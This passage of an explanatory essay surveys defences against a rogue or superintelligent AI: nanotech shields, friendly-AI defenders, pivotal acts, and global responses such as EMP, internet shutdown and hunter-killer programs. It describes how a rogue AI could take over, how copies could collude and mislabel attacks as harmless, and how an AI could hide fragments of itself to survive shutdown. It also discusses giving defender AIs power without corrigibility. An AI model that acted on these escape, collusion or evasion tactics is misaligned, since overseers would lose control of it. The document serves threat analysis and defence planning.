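If that result held up, people would be safer than any shield could make them, because the replicators would fail by themselves. But the result was preliminary and concerned machines made in one way. The Lifeboat Foundation also proposes large bunkers, where people could raise families, in case NanoShield fails.

The Foresight Institute is more concerned with who would control a shield. It proposes a "multipolar" shield, in which many parties own separate parts and each part watches for attacks and for misbehaviour by the others. If one part misbehaves, the rest together have enough force to stop it. All the parties would agree on published rules and switch on their parts at the same time.

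The sensors in such a shield would have to look into laboratories and perhaps homes, since a small building could produce a lot of weapons. The institute wants the sensors to encrypt their data and reveal it only when it meets criteria everyone has agreed in advance. It borrows Ben Garfinkel's analogy of a sniffer dog, which tells the police whether a bag contains explosives but nothing else about its contents.

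Encryption wouldn't solve the whole problem. The other parts of a shield can see when one part attacks someone, but they can't easily see when it leaks secrets. The precedent of ThinThread is also discouraging. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, developed this surveillance system, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and later adopted a system without those protections.

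### Could anyone design one?

Dan Offutt, a computer scientist at Philips Laboratories, argued in a 1989 online discussion that even the best AI could never design a working active shield. Some problems are easy to state but take an astronomical amount of computing to solve. *Swamping AI-based design with computational complexity* (Offutt, 1989) gives the example of finding the shortest route through a million cities. Offutt thought that designing a shield was far more complicated than that, and that a faster designer therefore wouldn't help.

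The discussion's moderator replied that this was true only of the best possible shield. Nobody can play perfect chess either, but many people and programs play it well. The example of the cities supports him, because programs have since found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns that is within 0.1% of the shortest possible length.

Offutt's better argument was that designing an artificial immune system would require knowing how hostile machines behave inside the human body, and that the only way to find out would be to infect people with them. Natural immune systems came from billions of years of such trials. Simulations and animal experiments might provide some of the missing knowledge, but a malicious AI could test its weapons on people while the defenders could not.

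Offutt recommended more work on static barriers and ways of sterilising an area. A barrier doesn't have to recognise what it keeps out, which is also why respirators are so useful against unknown diseases. Sterilising is less attractive because cleaning up even one outbreak of grey goo might mean severely disrupting the area physically, according to a warning from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle quote.

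### Attacks on harmless things

A shield that patrols the whole world has to ignore many harmless particles. The air over a residential part of a city contains about 60 million specks of dust per cubic metre. In Freitas's plan for protecting every plant, animal and fungus, the machines examine about 10^19 cells a second. If they misjudged one in a trillion, they would raise ten million false alarms every second.

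A second check with the same error rate would reduce this to about one false alarm a day if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. But an unusual crystal or a new medical implant could fool both, and the shield might then attack it wherever it occurred. People could require a human to confirm each attack, but that would slow the shield down, and the replicators in the warning-time example double every 17 minutes.

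Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, replied to Freitas in 2000 that a nanotechnology shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". In Nanotechnology Now (2004), the writer of the book *Nano* was also wary of active shields, describing them as "seemingly suicidal" and proposing a "superswarm" instead, while conceding that this was insane in its own way.

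Freitas and Merkle reply to Joy that blocking research on defences would leave attackers unopposed, because responsible groups would obey a ban and some others wouldn't. They support banning the most dangerous machines, but not the whole technology. They report that by late 2003 Joy himself was saying that people should do what they could to give "the good guys a head start".

This reply shows that having no defence is dangerous, but not that a shield would be safe. People could avoid some of the danger by building the sensors first, since a satellite that looks for hot spots or a station that counts particles can't attack anybody. They could wait to give machines permission to destroy things until there was real evidence that someone was close to making a replicator, although waiting would lose some of the advantage of preparation.

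### Weapons that don't copy themselves

A malicious AI with nanotechnology might prefer to make ordinary weapons in a factory, such as swarms of insect-sized drones. Drexler came to think such weapons were a more likely danger than grey goo. Much of the case for active shields fails against them. The drones wouldn't feed on the biosphere, so defenders couldn't detect them by looking for hot forests or for strange particles that double in number every few minutes. The factory's heat wouldn't distinguish it from other factories. The defenders would also lose their advantage during the copying stage, because the AI could finish its weapons indoors before using any.

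Defenders would then have to inspect factories, a much more political task. Peterson and colleagues doubt that present monitoring could do this. They point out that the illegal drug trade has survived decades of efforts to stop it, even though it moves far more material than a secret weapons laboratory would.

Keeping general-purpose machines rare might help. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes dividing nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. People could make approved products cheaply in special-purpose systems, so few would have a reason to break the safety rules. A rogue AI would then find fewer machines it could use to make weapons, though it might still build its own.

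### An attacker who designs faster

When Freitas listed the defenders' advantages, he assumed that both sides had equally good technology, but a superintelligence might have better technology than the defenders. It could study the shield's sensors and design a replicator that looked like pollen, or one that stayed dormant in places the patrols rarely visited. If it could produce a new design every hour while the defenders needed a month to update their machines, the shield might stop the first attack but miss later ones.

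Peterson and colleagues want the shield's design to be open, because nobody would trust a secret one. But the AI could then use the plans to rehearse attacks. The defenders could publish the rules about whom the shield may attack and keep some details of its sensors secret, but that would bring back part of the trust problem.

The AI might also take over the shield, which would give it armed machines in every country and perhaps inside every person. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat secure computing as a precondition for the project. Formal verification could help protect the rules that decide when the machines may attack, if those rules were simple enough to specify, but it couldn't prove that the sensors would recognise every weapon.

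Even a cleverly designed replicator would need energy, raw materials and time to copy itself. Defenders would do best to base their alarms on those needs instead of a list of known designs. For example, an unexplained loss of plant matter is suspicious even if nobody can find the machine responsible. Such alarms would catch a large attack on the biosphere more reliably than a small one aimed at people.

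### Who would control it?

A worldwide shield that could stop any hostile machine could probably stop any army too. Whoever controlled it might gain a decisive strategic advantage without intending to. The Foresight Institute admits to a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It still supports a multipolar shield, partly because it expects someone to build a worse one otherwise.

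Getting to a shared shield would be dangerous too. Engineers could probably simulate advanced nanomachines well before anyone could build them, and Drexler suggested using the time in between to design defences. Peterson and colleagues call this designing ahead, but they doubt that people will use the time well. Once the designs exist, each country has to worry that another will build them first. Even a country that wants peace might strike first out of fear, and Peterson and colleagues see "no simple answer".

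If everyone switched on the shield together, nobody would have a reason to strike first. But the most powerful countries would have to give up much of their military lead, and a country able to build a shield within these limits could also build one that exceeds them. The institute hopes that trade, defence pacts and agreements among scientists will make sharing more attractive. These have sometimes restrained governments, but they have never been used to persuade a superpower to share control of a weapon like this.

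### Will defences have improved by then?

Some critics of Yudkowsky's scenario argue that it imagines a future weapon being used against present-day defences. They expect nanotechnology to develop in stages and spread through society instead of appearing suddenly in one AI's laboratory. By the time anyone can build a dangerous replicator, people should have had years of practice with less capable machines and time to see the danger coming. Other inventions may also have made people harder to kill. In the most extreme version of the argument, some people will have moved their minds into computers, where no virus or nanomachine in the blood could reach them.

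This is a good reason not to assume that the world would face a first nanotechnology attack with only today's technology. The experts who doubted that a dangerous advance could surprise close observers of the field would presumably agree. The argument is strongest if many companies and countries have similar AI systems, because the people designing defences would then also have the best tools for designing replicators.

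The argument is weaker if one AI gets far ahead and works in secret, since the intermediate machines that should serve as a warning might never reach the public. It also depends on people building defences once they are able to, which they had not done with respirators by 2025. A nanotechnology shield would cost far more and would guard against something that has never happened. The infrared satellites and sampling stations Freitas recommended would be a cheaper start, and they could also track fires, pollution and disease in the meantime.

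## Could friendly AI systems stop a malicious one?

Friendly AI systems could probably stop a malicious one of similar ability if people had built them, trusted them and let them act in time. It is much less clear whether they could stop a superintelligence. Most defences against hacking, disease and nanomachines work badly if the attacker is a better hacker, biologist or engineer than the defenders, but a friendly AI might match the attacker's skill. It could find and fix software flaws, trace stolen money, expose impostors, design medicines during an epidemic and direct "hunter-killer" programs that delete the attacker's copies.

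### The case for optimism

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that if someone malicious can build an evil AI, well-funded groups with good intentions can build AIs that specialise in stopping it. He compared these AIs to a police force. Criminals can buy most of the tools the police use, but they seldom defeat the police of a rich country, partly because the police have far more people and money.

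Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, states the idea more precisely. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence roughly means money, computing power and anything else its owner can use in many ways later.

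The name comes from game theory. In Hex, a board game in which an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method as if they were the second player. Both players would win, which is impossible. This proof shows only that the first player has a strategy at least as good as the second player's, not what that strategy is.

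A 99-to-1 lead in resources keeps defenders safe from a rogue AI only if they can grow roughly as fast as it does. Suppose friendly AIs and the people they work for control 99% of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1%. If the defenders can copy every method the rogue AI uses to grow, both sides grow at the same rate and the rogue AI still has 1% in fifty years. But if the rogue AI doubles its resources every year while the defenders' resources grow by 50%, it overtakes them in about 16 years.

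Christiano offers this as an assumption for use in other arguments and doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. In a long comment on the post, Wei Dai wrote that it would be better to call it a goal. If people can't achieve it, Wei Dai argued, it would make more sense to try to stop unaligned AIs from arising, either by gaining a big enough advantage or by getting the world's governments to work together.

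### Strategies that defenders can't copy

Some strategies work only for the side that minds ruin less. In a made-up example, a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources demands enough to bring its share to 30%. It threatens that if people refuse, it will do something that has a 10% chance of destroying everyone, including itself. People value their present position at 100 and keeping 70% of the resources at 95, because they could still live well on that. Refusing is worth only 90 to them on average, so they might give in. They could make the same threat in return, but the AI has little to lose. If it values resources in proportion to how much it has, it would prefer even a 4% chance of getting 30% to keeping its 1%.

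A surprise attack is also hard to copy. Hex players see each other's moves, but a rogue AI can prepare in secret, and if its first strike succeeds, there may be nobody left to imitate it. People could use the equivalent strategy by destroying the AI first, but they would have to know that it exists and where it is running.

Wei Dai's main objection is that a friendly AI that respects the mistakes of the people it serves will do worse than an AI that doesn't. Christiano wants a friendly AI to be corrigible, which means that it lets people correct it and keeps them in control. But those people may never approve a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. A malicious AI has no such supervisors, and it can exploit the errors of the people who supervise its opponents.

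Christiano replied that people wouldn't have to choose each step. They could ask the AI to acquire resources and keep those resources under human control, and it would use everything an unaligned AI knew to judge which ones were useful. Wei Dai suspected him of switching between narrow instructions, which make the AI safe, and broad ones, which make it competitive. This difficulty is serious because an order like "keep us in control" lets the AI compete but also leaves it to decide much of what control means.

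Christiano also worries that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would shrink the defenders' 99% share even without a conflict.

### Byrnes's reply

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful friendly AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) One of his reasons is that attack may be easier than defence. For example, a malicious AI might need to deceive only one government to start a nuclear war. Friendly AIs couldn't use the same strategy in defence, because starting a second nuclear war wouldn't help anyone.

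People may also not trust their own AIs enough to use them. Suppose an AI asks its owners for permission to disable several foreign data centres within the hour, saying it has detected a rogue AI there. A malicious AI might make the same request as a friendly one in an emergency, so sensible owners would want to investigate first, and the rogue AI could move in the meantime.

Byrnes's argument about resources weakens the case that friendly AIs could stop a malicious one by outnumbering it. Friendly AIs have other work to do, such as writing software or helping doctors, and their owners might not want to pay for them to guard everyone else. If the defenders have 99 times as much computing power as the attacker but use only 1% of it for defence, they are defending with about as much as the attacker has.

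Finally, people would need to prevent malicious AIs from appearing, since beating one doesn't stop someone from building another, and a single loss might be final. If friendly AIs had a 95% chance of defeating each attacker, and one attacker appeared every year, they would have only about a 36% chance of defeating all of them over 20 years.

Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the only workable remedies may be extreme. People could use force to prevent anyone from creating an AGI. They could let friendly AIs defend the world without being corrigible, meaning the AIs wouldn't wait for permission or stop when told to. Or they could build a massive defence against all AGIs after one caused a catastrophe, if enough people survived to do it.

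He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these. It is hard to build an AI that is both safe and powerful enough, responsible people would be reluctant to use it aggressively, and small errors in carrying out such a plan could be disastrous.

### Objections to Byrnes

Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks an intelligent system would recommend against trying to take over the world because the plan would be very risky. He points out that a takeover includes overthrowing the government of China, probably on the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI systems China has. This is a reasonable argument about an AI that has rivals of similar ability and something to lose. It gives little reassurance about an AI, or a person directing one, whose only aim is destruction.

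Other critics accept part of Byrnes's argument. In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, by Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), Seth Herd recommends Byrnes's essay, especially on nuclear weapons, which Herd regards as the biggest risk. But he thinks defences could work for a while against AGIs that can't yet plan and invent at a truly superhuman level. He expects them to give people months or years, which might be crucial if used well. Barten replied that researchers have very different attackers in mind, and might agree on whether attackers or defenders would win if they first agreed on the scenario. For now he would plan for both outcomes.

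Some of the obstacles Byrnes describes are easier to remove than others. No law can make disease easier to stop than to spread, but governments could set aside computing power for defence and decide in advance what a defensive AI may do without human approval. Byrnes is right that they may not do this, but that doesn't show that friendly AIs would lose whatever people did.

### What the law would allow

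A defensive AI that obeys its owners has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. Barten and Martin describe five legal forms such an AI could take.

| Form | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | It has few legal powers outside its clients' servers |
| Police force | Act against an AI that breaks the law | It must wait for a crime and stay on its own territory |
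| Army | Act against attackers abroad | Other countries may treat its actions as war |
| Security service | Act in secret at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a wider conflict |
| Sovereign, an AI that has taken over the functions of a state | Do whatever the constitution permits | People may not accept its authority |

A malicious AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people, anywhere it can reach. It might also gain a lot of power legally, for example by persuading officials to rely on it, and then police would have no crime to act on. Its owner might even support it. Barten and Martin mention people who would want an AI to run the world because they think it would do a better job, and owners who don't believe their AI is dangerous.

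The defenders have legal advantages too. They can raise money openly, order equipment, appear on television and ask a power company for help. If the owner of a misbehaving AI agrees that it must be stopped, the defenders may not need special powers. Barten and Martin suggest that putting defensive AI under government control would give it more legal freedom. They also consider more permissive laws, but warn that these might themselves threaten citizens and would be hard to pass.

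Waiting for permission to act also takes time. A court order that took a day would have come too late to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Permission granted in advance could solve part of this problem if it covered only limited, reversible actions, such as disconnecting a client's own machines. A defensive AI would need much wider powers to pursue an attacker through other people's computers.

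### One failure may be enough

Barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that each layer catches some of what the others miss. But they add that the whole defence fails if the attacker wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, which they call the single domain theorem. This is true almost by definition, though it is uncertain whether any single domain is sufficient. They suggest that engineering an extremely deadly disease might be.

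One neglected domain could greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker can try five independent routes, each protected by three layers of defence, and every layer stops 80% of attacks. The attacker has a 0.2^3, or 0.8%, chance of getting through a given route and about a 4% chance of getting through at least one of the five. If one route has only a single layer, the total rises to about 23%. Friendly AIs would then do far more good by strengthening that route than by adding a fourth layer to the others.

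### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people could deny an advanced AI any workable way of seizing power. He worries most about superhuman strategies, which people couldn't think of beforehand or wouldn't recognise until too late. He concludes that blocking these would require superhuman help, both to anticipate attacks and to spot them in progress.

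Some researchers think that only another superintelligent agent could keep a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith finds this hypothesis worryingly plausible. If it is true, people can protect themselves from one superintelligent agent only by creating others, which could join it in taking over. Safety would then depend on giving the defenders the right goals or preventing them from conspiring.

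The argument can fail at several points. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose safeguards based on physics and mathematics, which would be at least a few exceptions to the premise that superhuman strategies can get round every fixed barrier. The help people need also doesn't have to come from a superintelligent agent. Carlsmith thinks a well-organised combination of weaker AIs, specialised AIs, systems that aren't agents and human workers might produce work of superhuman quality, much as thousands of engineers with good tools can design a modern airliner that none of them could design alone.

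Having more workers can't always make up for lower ability. In a comment on Carlsmith's *How might we solve the alignment problem*, a reader pointed out that a team of four-year-olds can always beat one five-year-old at lifting weights, but some number of five-year-olds can beat any number of four-year-olds. This is presumably because only so many children fit around the weight. Some intellectual work may be similar, because a plan that depends on considering many facts at once is hard to divide among workers who can each consider only a few.

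Defensive AIs would also have to watch enough of what an attacker does. Suppose they inspect one in a thousand of its actions at random and recognise every harmful one they inspect. An attacker that needs only five harmful actions has a 99.5% chance that the defenders inspect none of them. If it needs 1,000, that chance falls to 37%. Even if the defenders detect one, the attacker may still win if it takes all 1,000 within a minute and they need an hour to respond. Better judgement wouldn't help the defenders in either case, and they would instead need to inspect more actions with the same resources and respond faster.

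Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs that are very useful but can't yet overpower humanity. People could use these to strengthen the world's defences before anyone builds a superintelligence, and to learn how to give later systems safe goals. He thinks that by the time full superintelligence exists, people will probably need to control AIs' goals as well as what they can do. He adds that an incomplete defence can still be useful, because an AI that expects to fail has less reason to attack.

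### Specialised services instead of agents

Drexler would build the defence differently. He expects advanced AI to be a large collection of services that each do a limited task with limited time and resources, and he objects to picturing it as a single mind with plans for the world. His example is a superhuman translator, which might need to know almost everything about history, chemistry and human motives but would still only take in one text and put out another, with no plan to carry out between jobs.

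A defence could combine many such services. One might check network records for signs of intrusion, another might work out how an unfamiliar protein behaves, and a third might predict how the public would react to a proposed response. Some would be agents, because software that fights off an intruder has to make decisions, but each would have a limited job. For major decisions, Drexler would have the services offer people several good plans with different tradeoffs. Military plans, for example, might differ in how they balance damage to the enemy against civilian deaths and international opinion. He argues that people would have time to choose because strategy unfolds fairly slowly, while AI handles the fast tactical work.

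Using AI services for specific tasks would remove much of the trust problem. People don't have to believe that a translator shares their values before they use it, and they can check one service's work with another. Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, claims that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. If so, Carlsmith's worry that defenders might join the attacker would be much less serious.

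However, a rogue AI might fight faster than people can choose between plans, which would put services that wait for those choices at a disadvantage. Companies have also moved towards agents since Drexler gave his talk, because customers want AI that can finish long jobs by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were products of that trend. They show that having useful services doesn't prevent dangerous agents from appearing.

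Drexler's proposal can be understood as a way to give defenders superhuman tools before they have to face a dangerous superintelligent agent. His report warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents or give more power to bad actors, and a follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, describes a world in which dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He also thinks security systems could one day be both harmless and effective enough to keep the peace between rival powers, but only if people prepare them beforehand.

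### Pivotal acts

Defenders who can't win every contest with malicious AI might instead attempt a pivotal act, a single step that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is a friendly AI that builds nanomachines to destroy the world's advanced AI chips. He uses it to show how drastic a step might have to be to work, and doesn't propose it as an actual plan.

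The case for a pivotal act follows from Byrnes's worry that even a 99% chance of stopping each attacker isn't good enough if attackers keep coming for centuries. Herd similarly concludes that the only lasting solutions are probably restricting who can have AGI or having someone benevolent take over. A pivotal act wouldn't help much against a rogue AI that had already spread widely, but people who had just defeated one might want to prevent the next.

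*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues against this kind of plan on political grounds. It rejects a future in which AI or a small unelected group controls humanity, even if everyone is well off. It therefore opposes giving a "good" AI more control or keeping advanced AI for a chosen few, and favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. A group that could destroy every other country's AI chips could probably also force those countries to do many other things.

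There are practical objections too. Destroying another country's data centres would look like an act of war, and the country might respond with nuclear weapons. A company known to be planning such an act would also frighten its rivals into racing ahead or attacking first. The AI that carried it out would need enormous power before anyone had seen it use that power safely, and if its makers had misjudged its goals, they would have given that power to a malicious AI.

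These objections apply less to a ban that many governments agree on and enforce with AI's help. Such a ban would be slower and easier to evade than one decisive act, but it wouldn't depend on a single company guessing correctly that its AI was safe.

### Defenders trained like the attacker

Much of the optimistic case assumes that the friendly AIs really are friendly. They might have the same faults as the attacker, especially if the attacker and the defenders' strongest AI are both copies of the best available model, since the training that made one malicious may have affected the other in the same way.

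If the defenders use copies of the attacker's model, how far they can rely on them depends on why the attacker is malicious. If a terrorist has removed a model's safeguards and told it to cause harm, an unmodified copy may be willing to fight it, though the same method might work on the copy. If training gave the model a hidden goal of gaining power, the defenders' copies may share it. The argument in Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* depends on AIs coordinating against people, which would be easier for copies with the same hidden goal than for unrelated models. The copies could report the attacker's actions as harmless, or leave vulnerabilities in a network they had agreed to secure.

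Using more copies of the same model would help little. Using models from several companies should help more, but those companies train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models may still share some faults. People could also rely on weaker AIs that they have more reason to trust, though these may not understand what the attacker is doing.

Carlsmith describes ways to make it harder for AIs to collude. People can limit the channels a defender and an attacker could use to communicate. They can reword messages before a defender reads them, which might remove a hidden signal. They can also mix fake attacks in with the real material and see whether the defender reports them. If 5% of the items are fakes, a defender that lets everything through has more than a 99% chance of letting through at least one fake in its first 100 items.

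That test fails if the defender can distinguish the fakes from real attacks, because it will then report only the fakes. A superintelligence might easily see the difference. Carlsmith thinks the situation looks "pretty rough" if people have to depend on untrusted AIs to oversee a superintelligence.

Similar training can also help the defenders. If they have a copy of the attacker, they can run it in a sealed test network to see which flaws it finds and how it tries to hide. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that, in software, the defender gains when both sides find the same flaws, because the defender can fix them first. The attacker may change after it escapes, so this advantage would shrink with time. The copy might also behave differently if it realised that people were studying it.

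## What could be done once a rogue AI had spread around the world?

People could probably slow down a rogue AI already running in many countries, but no known method would reliably get rid of it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses: setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing programs that compete with the AI or delete it. Vermeer chose these because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He told Vox that people suggest such wild options as if they were workable.

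He considers an AI that no longer needs people to maintain it, can act in the physical world, and threatens people on a huge scale. An AI that still depended on people to run power plants and chip factories would be easier to fight, so his conclusions apply to a late stage of the crisis.

### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion at the edge of space produces an electromagnetic pulse. Radiation from the bomb knocks electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which creates a very short, powerful burst of radio waves. The burst induces a voltage in any piece of metal it meets. At its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a one-centimetre wire picks up

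50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which can destroy the small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through power lines and might wreck the electricity grid.

According to 112.ua, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, and the electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. A pulse's effect on modern electronics is hard to predict. Many devices have some protection against static electricity, which also helps against a pulse, but the amount varies. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the overall effect without trying it.

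Buildings give further protection. Metal walls without windows cut the strength of the pulse to about a tenth, so the one-centimetre wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Vermeer suspects that large data centres, the most likely targets, are among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might therefore destroy the power lines outside but leave the AI's computers working. The power loss would still disrupt the AI once its backup generators ran out of fuel, but hospitals and water pumps depend on the same lines.

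Bigger bombs wouldn't help much, because the pulse stops getting stronger above a certain explosive power. Exploding them higher up would cover more ground with a weaker pulse. At the best height, one bomb gives more than three-quarters of the maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it, the attackers would need

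0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

They would also have to leave gaps between the explosions so that the upper atmosphere could recover, and Vermeer doesn't know how long those gaps would need to be. An AI that noticed the first explosion could use the time to disconnect spare machines from their cables, which would make the machines harder to damage.

The greatest danger is nuclear war. Other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding above their territory and knocking out their electricity, which would look like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer thinks even friendly countries might retaliate unless the United States had first convinced them of its intentions.

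He concludes that a pulse may not be viable. It would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and people in a city without power or water would probably fare worse than an AI that runs on a computer in a metal building and has a backup copy somewhere else.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. The internet has no central switch because it consists of around 200,000 separately managed networks. Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it.

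One option is to interfere with internet routing. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to tell its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, data can no longer reach those addresses. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own in October 2021, and its services went offline for about six hours. If the largest networks, which connect all the others, withdrew their announcements at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable.

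The American government would need to control nearly all those large networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also undo the changes. A more secure version of the protocol would be easier to shut down, because it relies on certificates from five regional registries, and anyone who controlled the certificates could cancel them. But few networks use it. In a small 2022 survey of network operators who care about security, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

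Another way is to attack the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical option. But the operators run nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world. Other computers also store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers went down.

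A rogue AI could work around a shutdown of the domain name system by saving the numerical addresses it needed. Domain names exist mainly because people find numbers hard to remember, so the shutdown might hurt people more than the AI.

The remaining way is to cut the physical connections. Networks meet at more than 1,000 internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. But traffic is concentrated in a few places. According to one estimate, between 50 and 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite or over private cables.

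A partial shutdown would slow the AI's spread much more than it would hinder planning among existing copies, because short messages get through even a slow connection. If a link that carries a billion bits per second drops to a hundredth of its speed, copying a terabyte of files takes nine days instead of a little over two hours.

None of these measures would delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to find the copies, and organise the search without the internet, while payments, food deliveries and emergency services were failing. A shutdown would therefore give people time but do great harm, so it is worth doing only if they have a plan for using that time.

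### Programs that fight the AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are somewhat more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. One such tool is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and fill them with pointless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. They would also change themselves to survive on new kinds of machines.

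Digital vermin might fail because the AI adapts faster than they do and wipes them out. They might also succeed but leave the world's computers clogged with programs that are very good at surviving. A built-in kill switch would let people clean up afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer considers the switch optional for that reason, and because cleaning up might not be the most urgent problem.

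The other kind is a "hunter-killer" AI, which would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them. A crude precedent is Welchia, a program released in 2003. It got into computers through the same flaw as a harmful program called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It also produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. A hunter-killer AI would have a harder task than Welchia, because a rogue AI would resist deletion and Blaster didn't.

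To beat an opponent that adapts, a hunter-killer AI might need as much independence as the rogue AI. People might then lose control of the hunter-killer too. Vermeer isn't sure anyone could make one that was both effective and controllable. Its main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines and get past their defences. That advantage would disappear if the rogue AI had already taken over the data centres.

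Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, with AI tools to attack the rogue AI, an internet shutdown to limit its spread, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse only if everything else fails. These measures can conflict. The AI tools need a network to reach infected machines, so shutting down the internet would also protect the rogue AI's surviving copies from those tools.

### Cutting power to data centres

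Vermeer leaves out local measures because he is looking for ones that work worldwide. But he says if people know where the AI is running, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. A power cut wouldn't look like a nuclear attack, and people could reverse it within hours if they had made a mistake.

It also takes advantage of the AI's need for specialised chips. Most of these chips are in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so governments could list the buildings in advance. Whoever cut the power would also have to stop the backup batteries and generators.

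Switching off the buildings where the AI is running works best in the first hours. Once the AI is in many countries, shutting it down depends on governments cooperating, because one refusal could leave it a place to recover. Suppose copies are running in 30 countries, and each government independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to switch off the right buildings. The chance that all of them agree is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

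Finding every copy would be hard even in a friendly country. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took more than a week to find the last running version of its research model, which was on OpenAI's own systems.

### Contain the AI, then remove it

A response plan has to specify which of these measures to use and when. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding this. It starts from the distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. People need a response plan for the first kind. For the second, they can only act beforehand to make recovery possible.

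Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against people. In an accidental one, no AI has to seek power. For example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money so fast that nobody can step in, or a society might depend on AI so heavily that it can't agree to switch it off.

Each kind has three classes of response:

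| Class | Against a hostile AI | After an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, use defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, human approval at set points |
| 1 | Shut down networks and computing centres, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up a national network |
| 2 | Shut down power and factories | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

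Class 0 measures affect no more than about one data centre. Class 2 measures could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher would use them only when humanity is about to lose control of its future.

He suggests moving up to the next class of measures when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage those measures would do. This rule could be dangerous if officials counted only the damage so far. A patient AI might do almost no harm until it was ready to win, and by then the measures might not work. Officials would have to act on the harm they expected, which would be much harder to justify in public.

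The response to a hostile AI has two stages. Containment takes away what the AI needs to operate, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Neutralisation then removes the AI, and has to come before people switch everything back on, or the surviving copies could spread again. For example, if a clean-up deletes 99.9% of a million copies, 1,000 are left, and if those double every day, there are about a million again in ten days.

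A clever AI would prepare for such restrictions. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, it splits up its files and hides the pieces on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program finds signs that the restrictions are ending, it puts the AI back together. The AI might run very slowly at first, but it would know why its last attempt had failed.

Gruetzemacher thinks hunter-killer programs would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they can't quickly cut the AI off from power or networks. During neutralisation, they would face an AI that was already short of resources. People could reconnect one small part of the network at a time and let the programs search it.

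The surest method is to leave the networks off or to replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the incident had already come close to destroying humanity. People would be very tempted to reconnect after a few weeks with no sign of the AI, and an AI that wanted to survive would hide during that time.

### Circuit breakers

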